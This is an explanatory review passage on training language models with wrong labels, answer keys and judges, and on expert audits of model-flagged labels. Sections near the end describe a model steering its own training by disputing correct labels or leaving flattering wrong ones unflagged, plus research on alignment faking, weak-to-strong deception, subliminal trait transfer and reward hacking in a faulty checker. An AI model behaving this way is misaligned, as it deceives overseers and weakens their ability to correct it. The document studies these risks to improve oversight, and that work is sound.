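where *p* is the model's probability for the recorded preference. If *ε* is 0, this is ordinary training. If *ε* is 0.5, the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 the model learns the opposite preference. One formula can therefore down-weight, drop or relabel an example. The estimate of *ε* can draw on the length of the replies, how predictable their text is and how strongly the model prefers one of them.

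The method worked well on planted errors. With 40% of the preferences in UltraFeedback reversed, Llama-3.1-8B chose the right reply in 79% of test pairs after training with the method, compared with 65% after ordinary preference training. But the researchers reversed preferences using a rule based on the same kinds of features, such as length, that the method uses to estimate *ε*, and human mistakes may not follow such a rule.

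The results on the original labels are less clear. In a test with the much smaller Pythia-1B, the method raised accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68% to 73%, but the model's own replies were no better than after ordinary training. A model judge preferred them to the starting model's replies 66.9% of the time with the method and 67.0% without it.

Xu and colleagues assume that each pair has an underlying human preference and that flipped labels come from outside causes, such as distraction or tampering. This fits a labeller who clicked the wrong button, but not one who holds a minority preference. Asking several other people about a disputed pair would help tell these cases apart. Nearly all of them should choose the other reply if the label was a slip, but they should be divided if it was a matter of taste.

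## Reinforcement learning when the answer key is wrong

In most of the training experiments above, a model learned to reproduce labels. For mathematics and programming, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead. The model writes its own solutions, and a program rewards each one whose final answer matches an answer key. The key replaces the supervisor's labels, but a wrong key affects training only by changing which of the model's own answers are rewarded.

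### How a wrong key changes the rewards

A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, and its advantage is

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and the model's eight attempts give 12 five times, 9 twice and 15 once.

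| Answer in the key | Advantage of 12 | Advantage of 9 | Advantage of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 15 (wrong) | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 40 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With either wrong key, the right answer gets no reward. If the key is 40, every attempt gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the key is 15, training also strongly reinforces a wrong answer, because only one attempt gave it.

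*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong key active if the model has some chance of producing it, and inactive otherwise. In practice, how active a key is varies by degree. If the wrong key is 15 and each attempt has a 1% chance of giving it, eight attempts will include a 15 about 8% of the time. A wrong key that comes from a misconception the model shares with its supervisor is likely to be active.

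### Online Label Refinement

In April 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed Online Label Refinement, which replaces some keys with the model's own majority answer during training. It has four steps:

1. Train on the original keys for the first few passes through the data (about five worked best). On each pass, record every problem's majority answer and the share of attempts that gave it.
2. Fit a straight line to these shares over time. Its slope must exceed a threshold, and 0.05 per pass worked best.
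3. Check that the current majority answer is also the one that has most often been the majority so far.
4. If the problem meets both conditions, reward the attempts that match the majority answer. Otherwise, keep using the original key.

Suppose the key is 15, and the majority answer appears in 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 of the eight attempts on five successive passes, so its share rises with a slope of 0.10 per pass. If the majority answer was 9 on the first pass and 12 on the other four, the method replaces 15 with 12. If the model had answered 12 on all eight attempts from the start, the slope would be zero and the wrong key would stay, but it would do little harm because no attempt would match it.

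Yang and colleagues observed that early in training, accuracy rose about as fast on problems with wrong keys as on problems with correct ones, because what the model learned from the correct keys carried over. The method relies on this pattern, which they prove occurs under certain conditions. One condition is that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the one in the wrong key. This condition fails when the model shares the supervisor's misconception.

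The researchers tested the method by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. To create inactive errors, they replaced answer keys with text the model was unlikely to write. For active errors, they used wrong answers the model had just produced. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, where the model scored 24.8% before this training.

| Wrong keys | Inactive, original keys | Inactive, refined | Gain in points | Active, original keys | Active, refined | Gain in points |
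|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 0.4 | 38.2% | 44.0% | 5.8 |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 5.7 | 37.0% | 38.7% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 8.8 | 35.5% | 41.9% | 6.4 |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 2.1 | 35.0% | 37.2% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 1.2 | 21.7% | 25.1% | 3.4 |

Refinement helped in every case, but the gains varied irregularly with the share of wrong keys, so part of them is probably due to chance differences between runs. With 50% active errors, the majority answer was right on over 90% of the problems the method selected and on less than 70% of the others. Dropping either of the two conditions lowered accuracy on the selected problems to about 80%.

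Yang and colleagues also tried discarding the keys and always rewarding the current majority answer, which gave 36.9% on the mathematics benchmarks. Refinement did clearly better than this with 50% active errors, about as well with 70%, and much worse with 90%. The keys therefore added useful information to the vote when half of them were right, but were worse than no keys when only a tenth were. On three tests outside mathematics, voting alone did better even with 50% active errors (57.7% against 53.9%).

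Selecting problems with a low loss, a standard method for noisy labels, lowered accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1% with 50% active errors. In this kind of training, a low loss often means only that all the attempts earned the same reward.

### Training on verified wrong keys

Earlier studies had reported that models learn almost as well from wrong keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of the "wrong" keys in one of these studies were right. That study had used a model's own answers as wrong keys when they did not match the original key. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers by hand and found that 8 were correct. Those 8 had not matched either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checking program did not recognise an equivalent form.

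The researchers had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each problem, then removed every problem whose answer key matched one of them. This left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. In a final hand check of 100 keys, they found none that were correct. After three passes of training on these problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than after training on correct keys, and no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in the required format. The drop in score grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

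These wrong keys were highly active because the same model had generated them before training. The model earned about 2.5 times as much reward from them as from correct keys, and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training rewards the model for mistakes it already tends to make.

Using random whole numbers as keys did even more damage, leaving the model 7 to 28 points below where it started. Most of these keys should have been inactive, so wasted attempts cannot fully explain the drop. Perhaps the model learns to guess when only lucky guesses earn a reward.

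Zhu and Kang then tried five improved training algorithms with half the keys wrong. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO with correct keys, including one that was designed for noisy rewards and given the true error rates. They did not test Online Label Refinement, which appeared a month later.

Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than after training on the originals.

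### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about the same kind of training. It measured the direction of a single training update instead of the final accuracy. An update changes all the model's weights using a whole batch of problems, so errors on different problems can cancel.

They computed the update twice from the same answers, once with correct rewards and once with altered ones, and scored how closely the two directions matched. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and a negative score means the altered rewards push the model away from the correct update. In one test they flipped the rewards of randomly chosen answers. In another they flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers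 right.

| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Scores slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. Random flips preserve the direction of the expected update because every answer's reward is equally likely to flip. If each reward *r* flips with probability *ε*, its expected value becomes (1 − 2*ε*)*r* + *ε*. Subtracting the group average removes the constant *ε*, which leaves the correct update multiplied by 1 − 2*ε*. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected update is 40% of its normal size.

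When the errors are on whole problems, the outcome depends on their coherence, meaning how far the errors on different problems push the weights in the same direction. If a share *ε* of the *B* problems in a batch have wrong labels, and errors and correct contributions have the same typical size, then

*R*² = *ε* × [1 + (*εB* − 1)*ρ*] / [1 + (*B* − 1)*γ*].

*R* is the size of the sideways part of the update relative to the correct update. *ρ* is the average alignment between errors on different problems, and *γ* is the average alignment between correct contributions. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and *γ* is 0.02, close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured in one model. If the errors are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), *R* falls from 0.32 in a batch of 50 problems to 0.04 in a batch of 5,000. If the errors are as aligned as the correct contributions (*ρ* = *γ*), *R* falls only from 0.35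 to 0.20 over the same range, and larger batches don't reduce it further.

Wilson and colleagues found that the errors of a majority vote were almost unrelated across problems. In all five models they examined, rewarding the majority answer gave an update in the same direction as rewarding the correct answer, to within measurement error.

Most rewards can be correct even when the majority answer is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training but 92% of the rewards were. Most of the wrong attempts also differed from the wrong majority answer, so they correctly earned nothing.

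### How far coherence explains the conflicting results

| | Zhu and Kang | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they altered | The key to a problem | The rewards of single answers |
| Source of the errors | The untrained model's wrong answers | Chance, or the length of the answer |
| Share altered | 10–100% | 5–30% |
| What they measured | Accuracy after three passes | Direction of one update |

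These differences explain part of the conflict even if coherence plays no role. When 30% of rewards are flipped at random, a right answer is still rewarded 70% of the time, whereas a wrong key denies it the reward on every attempt. When all the keys are wrong, no correct signal remains. At 10% wrong keys, Zhu and Kang found a loss of only 1.5 points. Smaller updates can also leave a model less accurate, even if they are in the right direction, because training usually stops after a fixed number of steps.

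Coherence clearly explains why random and rule-based flips had different effects at the same share of errors. It may not explain the damage in Zhu and Kang's experiment, where the wrong keys were a model's own mistakes. Wrong majority votes are also a model's own mistakes, and Wilson and colleagues found them to be nearly unrelated across problems. Zhu and Kang did not measure the coherence of their errors.

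Another difference is that their keys stayed fixed while the model changed. Wilson and colleagues tested the effect of a fixed key by using majority votes from the untrained model, which were nearly as accurate as the current model's votes (33% correct against 35%). The old votes produced only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for current votes. Repeating the same problems for three passes may also have let the errors accumulate. The human mistakes in the database queries could be coherent, for instance if an annotator misread the same column in many questions, but no one has measured this either.

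Gupta and Joshi also conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, but random errors can still do harm. In one study they cite, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark from 76% to 72%, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

Errors that follow a rule are most destructive when they reward something that interferes with finding the right answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic using a checker with deliberate errors built in. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code and invent the code's output, and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word but kept doing the arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64%.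 When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model switched to another format, and the errors only slowed training.

### Which errors a model takes over from a judge

When no answer key exists, developers often use another model as a judge. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which of the judge's errors pass to the model being trained. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so guessing had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the judge would accept the answer more than half the time.

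A grader's errors on single answers hardly generalise to new questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern a model could learn. On the training questions, it accepted 83–85% of the trained models' wrong answers, so the models had memorised which ones it accepts. On new questions, it accepted 35–36%, about the rate expected by chance. Correct verdicts generalised just as little. Training with an answer key or a much stronger judge corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than training without either.

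Doubts about a whole kind of question did spread to questions outside the training data. At its default setting, one judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance made it stricter. It then rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the other such capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused, so it had not forgotten most of them.

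To confirm the cause, they copied another judge's verdicts and changed only the ones for the 12 answers. Llama refused to answer for 31% of the known former capitals when the grader rejected none of the 12, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all of them. A panel of five judges did not solve the problem, because the judges were unsure about the same answers. Overall accuracy and the share of refusals did not reveal the problem.

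In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic test, a model could avoid false rejections by reformatting its answer, but here it could avoid them only by withholding the answer. A supervisor who wrongly rejects true statements about one subject may therefore teach a model to avoid that subject.

### When a vote can replace the key

Yue and Vance also trained models using answer keys built from the models' own answers. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Across six combinations of model and dataset, models trained this way scored an average of 0.2 points out of 100 lower than those trained with the real answer key, give or take about one point. They refused only 9–11% of the questions about former capitals that they had known.

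On one of the three datasets, the real key rejected 37–39% of correct answers because it listed too few valid forms. A judge that could see the reference answers scored 3.1 points higher than the vote on average.

The vote worked only where agreement was a good sign of accuracy. In five of the six combinations, an answer became more likely right than wrong once between 8 and 23 of the 32 samples agreed, depending on the combination. For Qwen on a trivia dataset, it took 29 agreeing samples, so a threshold of 20 accepted many answers that were probably wrong, and the vote scored 3.4 points below the key. Raising the threshold to 27 closed the gap. A developer needs some verified answers to find the right threshold.

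Drawing more samples does not fix a majority vote when the model's most common answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes chance variation in the vote, which shrinks as samples are added, from a wrong underlying majority, which remains. If a model answers a true-or-false question correctly 40% of the time, a majority vote of three samples is right 35% of the time, and a vote of 101 samples is right about 2% of the time.

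The majority answer is often wrong on hard problems. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found a wrong majority on 26% of the questions in a standard mathematics benchmark and on 73% of those in a competition set. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that rewarding a wrong majority answer makes it more common in the next round. Agreement among the votes can therefore rise while accuracy falls.

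*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a small model trained on its own majority votes ended up answering "1" to nearly every problem, so its errors became fully coherent. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its average reward rose. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, every reward based only on the model's own outputs led to collapse on large training sets within about 1,000 steps.

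Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps, too few to rule this out. By step 20, the vote was already behind the correct key in the accuracy of the majority of 64 answers, which had risen by 3 points with the vote and 10 with the key. The accuracy of single answers had risen by similar amounts, 24 points with the vote and 26 with the key.

Freezing the votes before training, as Yue and Vance did, prevents this feedback, but old votes may provide a weaker signal, as Wilson and colleagues found. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) keeps updating the votes but rewards a majority answer only if it has a large share of the attempts and a clear lead over the next answer. This filters out weak majorities, which GRPO would otherwise amplify, but not wrong answers with strong support.

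Some outside verification can help. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment in which a formal proof checker screened the majority answers, and the results nearly matched those from correct answer keys (35.4% against 35.6%). In another, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

A vote can safely replace a key if verified examples show that, where the two disagree, the vote is more accurate on each kind of question and not just overall. The developer also has to keep measuring accuracy on verified problems during training, because the reward can rise while the model collapses. If the key is still right about half the time, using it together with the vote is likely to work better than discarding it. None of the agreement tests would protect against a misconception the model repeats consistently.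 If 30 of 32 sampled answers were that antibiotics cure the flu, the vote would pass the threshold and training would reinforce the myth.

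## Expert review when the model may be mistaken or misleading

An expert can catch a misconception that the models and the labels share, but only by judging each case independently. Reviewers often read the model's objection first, and a persuasive objection can help them find a real labeling error or lead them to overturn a correct label.

### Objections to answers rated flawless

OpenAI ran an early test of this kind of review. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that critiques other models' answers, mainly computer code. In one example, a function was supposed to open only files in the folder "/safedir". The code checked whether a file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that files in another folder whose name started the same way would also pass.

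The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a labeller had rated flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second contractor who saw no criticism gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless.

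CriticGPT's criticisms therefore had a precision of about 24%, as judged by people who had read them. The gap between 24% and 6% has several possible causes. CriticGPT criticized only some answers, which probably had more errors than average, and its criticisms helped contractors find those errors. The criticisms may also have persuaded some contractors that a good answer was bad. To measure that effect, other reviewers would have to rate the same answers without seeing the criticisms.

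CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues compared criticisms written by people, by models, and by teams in which a person edited CriticGPT's draft. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per criticism. Working alone, they missed serious problems more often than CriticGPT but raised far fewer false or trivial objections. The teams covered about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false objections, because the reviewers mostly kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

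Longer criticisms caught more bugs and contained more false claims. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate criticisms and choosing the one with the highest value of

quality score + *k* × number of comments.

A higher *k* favours recall over precision. The paper does not establish which setting produces the best chatbot, because it never trains one on the corrected ratings. It also warns that a critic may remove some human biases while adding consistent biases of its own.

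### Sending people only the doubtful labels

Reviewing every label is expensive. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, propose a method that asks people about only a small share of them. The first labels come from a language model, GPT-4o, and people correct its mistakes:

1. GPT-4o chooses the better reply in each pair.
2. A reward model trains on these choices and then scores both replies in every pair.
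3. The method ranks the pairs by the preferred reply's score minus the other reply's score. Labels near the top are probably right, and those near the bottom are probably wrong.
4. At the very bottom, where the reward model opposes the label about as strongly as it supports the labels at the top, the method flips the label automatically. People label the pairs just above these.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the higher-ranked GPT-4o labels. The cycle then repeats.

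On HH-RLHF, people labelled 6% of the pairs, and accuracy rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% for the reward model. On a set of Reddit summaries, labelling 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each human label raised accuracy 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair on HH-RLHF, and 5 times as much on the summaries. In a test on HH-RLHF that started from a smaller model's labels, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% when people labelled some pairs.

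These savings depend on what counts as a correct label. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the existing human labels, flipped the labels that conflicted with its scores (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries) and treated the result as correct. This favours a method that also finds errors with a reward model. In support of the flips, they report that a chatbot trained on the flipped HH-RLHF labels won 55.7% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels. On the summaries, the difference was only 0.8 points. The judge was another language model, so the flips may have removed minority preferences as well as mistakes. Because no new reviewers took part, the experiments also don't show how people would respond to a model's objection.

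### Whether reviewers defer to the model

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on two mistakes people make with automated advice. They follow wrong advice (errors of commission), or they miss problems that the tool did not point out (errors of omission). In label review, a reviewer would make the first mistake by overturning a correct label because the model disagrees with it, and the second by accepting a wrong label because the model did not flag it.

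In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people and a fact-checking model judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The fact-checking model was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote of the human raters on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checking model was least confident, the human vote was more accurate (71.3% against 60.5%). Using the human vote for those 280 and the model's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

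The researchers then showed raters different parts of the model's output for these uncertain sentences. When raters saw only search results and quoted evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong (61.5% without help and 64.0% with it). Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the model was right but significantly lowered it where the model was wrong. Combining the model's confident verdicts with votes from raters who saw only evidence gave the best overall accuracy, 91.3%.

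After more practice, the raters became more accurate on their own, and the evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than working alone. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether assistance helps. The raters also saw only cases where the model was unsure, whereas a flag usually comes from a confident model. A confident model's objections should be right more often but may also be harder to resist.

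Explanations from a model hurt people's judgment in one study and helped it in another. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked a model's answers against a source document. An explanation from a language model made them rely on the answers more and miss more errors than when they had only the document. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from a US law-school admission test with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They answered 48.5% correctly when they saw only the model's answers and 72.5% when they also saw its explanations.

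The difference may come from how easily people could check the explanation. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the model's output is easier than solving the task alone. A law-school admission question usually contains all the information needed to check an argument, but checking a claim about a long document requires searching the document. Even on the admission test, people with explanations gave the right answer on only 47.5% of the questions the model got wrong.

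*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also describes a study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju of 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have accepted. A supervisor who reviews disputes over their own labels may likewise reject valid corrections from the model.

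Presenting a model's reasoning more clearly can help reviewers find mistakes in it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to check solutions to school arithmetic problems and find the faulty step, if there was one. Participants were right 73.5% of the time with ordinary text and 85.6% with an interactive diagram of the steps. But 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool contained a planted error, and reviewers may look less carefully when most of a model's objections are sound.

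### How a model could gain from influencing its labels

If a model's objections change its own training data, they also influence its later behaviour. Suppose a model tends to flatter users, and some of the supervisor's labels mistakenly favour flattering replies. The model could preserve this tendency by disputing correct labels that favour frank replies, or by leaving the mistaken labels undisputed. An expert who reviews only the flagged labels can notice correct ones among them, which lower precision, but can't see the mistaken labels that the model didn't flag, which lower recall.

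A model can mislead reviewers without planning to. If it rates flattering replies more highly, it will disagree with labels that favour frank ones, even if it reports its judgements faithfully. A truth probe might find labels that the model represents as false but does not dispute. It is less useful for preferences, which are often neither true nor false.

No published experiment appears to show a model contesting correct labels, or ignoring wrong ones, to steer its own training. The closest evidence comes from Greenblatt and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models can change their output during training to preserve a goal, as Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*. Jain and colleagues warn that future models might sabotage the rating process, but they did not test this.

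### Weak-to-strong deception

*Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied where a strong model's behaviour gets worse when its training objectives conflict. A weak model labelled which of two replies was more harmless, and a strong model trained on those labels. In one version, the strong model also earned a reward for harmful choices. In another, it also trained on labels for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

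They compared each strong model with a copy trained without the conflict and collected the test examples that only the copy got right. Their deception score is

examples lost where the strong model knows the answer and the weak one does not / all examples lost.

A model counts as able to answer a question if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right choice a probability of at least 75%. If the strong model loses 100 correct answers because of the conflict, and only the strong model is able to answer 40 of those questions, the score is 0.4.

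When the researchers trained reward models, the scores were around or above 0.2 in both versions, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2 model. The scores rose as the capability gap widened. This matters for label review because some of the losses were on examples where the supervisor could not have noticed them.

A high score does not show intent to deceive. If only the strong model could answer 40% of the examples that the copy got right, losses spread at random would also give a score of 0.4. This baseline rises with the strong model's capability, because a more capable model can answer more examples that its supervisor can't. Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than this set of examples and concluded that stronger models are more prone to deceive. But the supervisor's labels are least reliable on those examples and give the right answer less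 support. A competing objective can therefore change the model's answer more easily there, even if the model has no representation of what its supervisor can answer.

When the researchers trained only on correct, confident labels, the scores did not fall. This does not rule out the simpler explanation, because the filter removes most of the training examples that the supervisor finds hard and leaves the model with little guidance on them. The scores fell somewhat when the researchers first trained an intermediate model and used it to supervise the strong one. In a separate comparison without conflicting objectives, the researchers acknowledge that they could not distinguish active deception from the effect of wrong labels.

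### Traits that pass through harmless-looking labels

A model that writes or chooses labels may also pass on traits unrelated to the task. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often.

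The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the prompt. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before it was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. After training with Qwen's default instructions, it mentioned wolves in up to 50% of answers when tested with the same instructions, but in at most 20% when tested with ChatGPT's instructions or none. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight new tasks, also with LoRA and a Qwen model, and presents a method that can detect and prevent it.

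Magistrali and colleagues showed that labels alone can pass a trait from a judge to a student model. A neutral student wrote lists of numbers, and a judge instructed to love a certain animal chose the best and worst list for each prompt. Training on these choices raised the student's preference for the animal, and training on the reversed choices lowered it. The effects varied between animals, and the judge and student were copies of the same model. The labels also isolated the bias, because the judge based them on how much more probable each list was with the biased instructions than with neutral ones.

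Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a weaker effect with the judge's ordinary scores. They trained two small models with GRPO on lists of numbers or invented syllables and detected a shift towards the judge's favourite animal in 17 of 46 set-ups. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and it rarely changed the animal the model named. When the judge liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the student's answers to questions about its own manner changed in four of twelve set-ups.

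An expert who reviews such labels one at a time may find nothing wrong, because either list of numbers is acceptable. The risk is therefore greatest for preference labels and close calls. If every question has one right answer and experts verify every label, the labels will be the same no matter which model proposed them.

### Blind adjudication

In blind adjudication, the expert doesn't know which answer came from the supervisor and which from the model. *TalkTag* (2026) used this procedure for a model that marks grammatical errors in transcribed speech. Reviewers saw the original sentence and the competing annotations, and rated each annotation correct, incorrect, ambiguous or unsure. The researchers revealed the sources only after the review was complete.

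Blinding keeps experts from deferring to the source, but it can also remove useful help. For example, CriticGPT's criticisms pointed out bugs that experienced programmers had missed. As a compromise, experts can record a judgement before they see the objection. *Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance. The developer can then see which verdicts the objection changed and ask another blind reviewer about those. Based on Google DeepMind's results, the developer could also show experts quoted evidence without the model's verdict. None of this helps if the expert shares the misconception or can't judge the question.

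### A second model of different origin

A second model from another developer can check the first model's objections and is less likely to pass on the same hidden traits. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families. But models from different developers still make many of the same errors, and the medical audit needed a second reviewer instructed to defend the answer key.

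A second model can also make correct labels wrong. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) had two models review another model's answers to 1,000 MMLU questions, and 786 of those answers were correct.

| Reviewing model | Correct when answering alone | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

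The two models were equally accurate on their own, but one improved the answers and the other made them worse. A developer should therefore choose a reviewer by how many wrong labels it corrects and how many correct labels it makes wrong on verified examples, not by its test score.

### Planted errors

A developer can estimate the model's recall by mixing known errors into the labels, as researchers do when they test detection methods. To measure the reviewers' deference directly, the developer can also write false objections to labels known to be correct and count how many the reviewers accept.

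Results from planted errors carry over to natural errors only if the two are similar. For CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs by hand and checked that a critic model sometimes missed them. These bugs were harder to find and more serious than the natural errors that people had already caught. McAleese and colleagues also trained models to recognise code that contractors had altered. Small models did poorly at this, but larger ones did better, so planted errors may look less natural to capable models.

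### A random check of unflagged labels

Random sampling is the safeguard that depends least on the model's honesty, because the model doesn't influence which labels the expert checks. It also covers errors that the model and the supervisor share. In an example from Bui and Mai, two review procedures gave different answers on only five of 48 reports on forecasts of electricity demand in Singapore. Checking those five showed that the procedures were equally accurate, but checking all 48 showed that each was right on only eight.

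Suppose a model flags 950 of 10,000 labels and experts uphold 475 of the flags, a precision of 50%. They then check 300 labels drawn at random from the 9,050 without flags and find that 6 are wrong, or 2%. The estimated number of missed errors is 2% of 9,050, or 181, and

recall ≈ 475 / (475 + 181) ≈ 72%.

This estimate is uncertain because it depends on only six errors. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong labels runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, which corresponds to between 67 and 389 missed errors and a recall between 55% and 88%. If the experts checked 1,200 labels and found 24 errors, the estimated recall would still be 72%, but its interval would narrow to about 64–80%. *TalkTag* used a larger sample. Its reviewers checked all 854 sentences in which the model had marked an error and 2,200 of those in which it had not.

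Expert mistakes matter more in this sample than among the flagged labels, because nearly all the unflagged labels are correct. If experts wrongly reject 1% of correct labels, they will reject about three correct labels in the sample of 300. Half of the six apparent errors could then be correct labels, so a second expert should check all six.

The subjects of the errors can be more informative than their number. If all six errors concern antibiotics, the supervisor and the model probably share a misconception. The developer should then check many more antibiotic labels, because a random sample of 300 would contain only about 17 labels from a subject with 500 unflagged ones.
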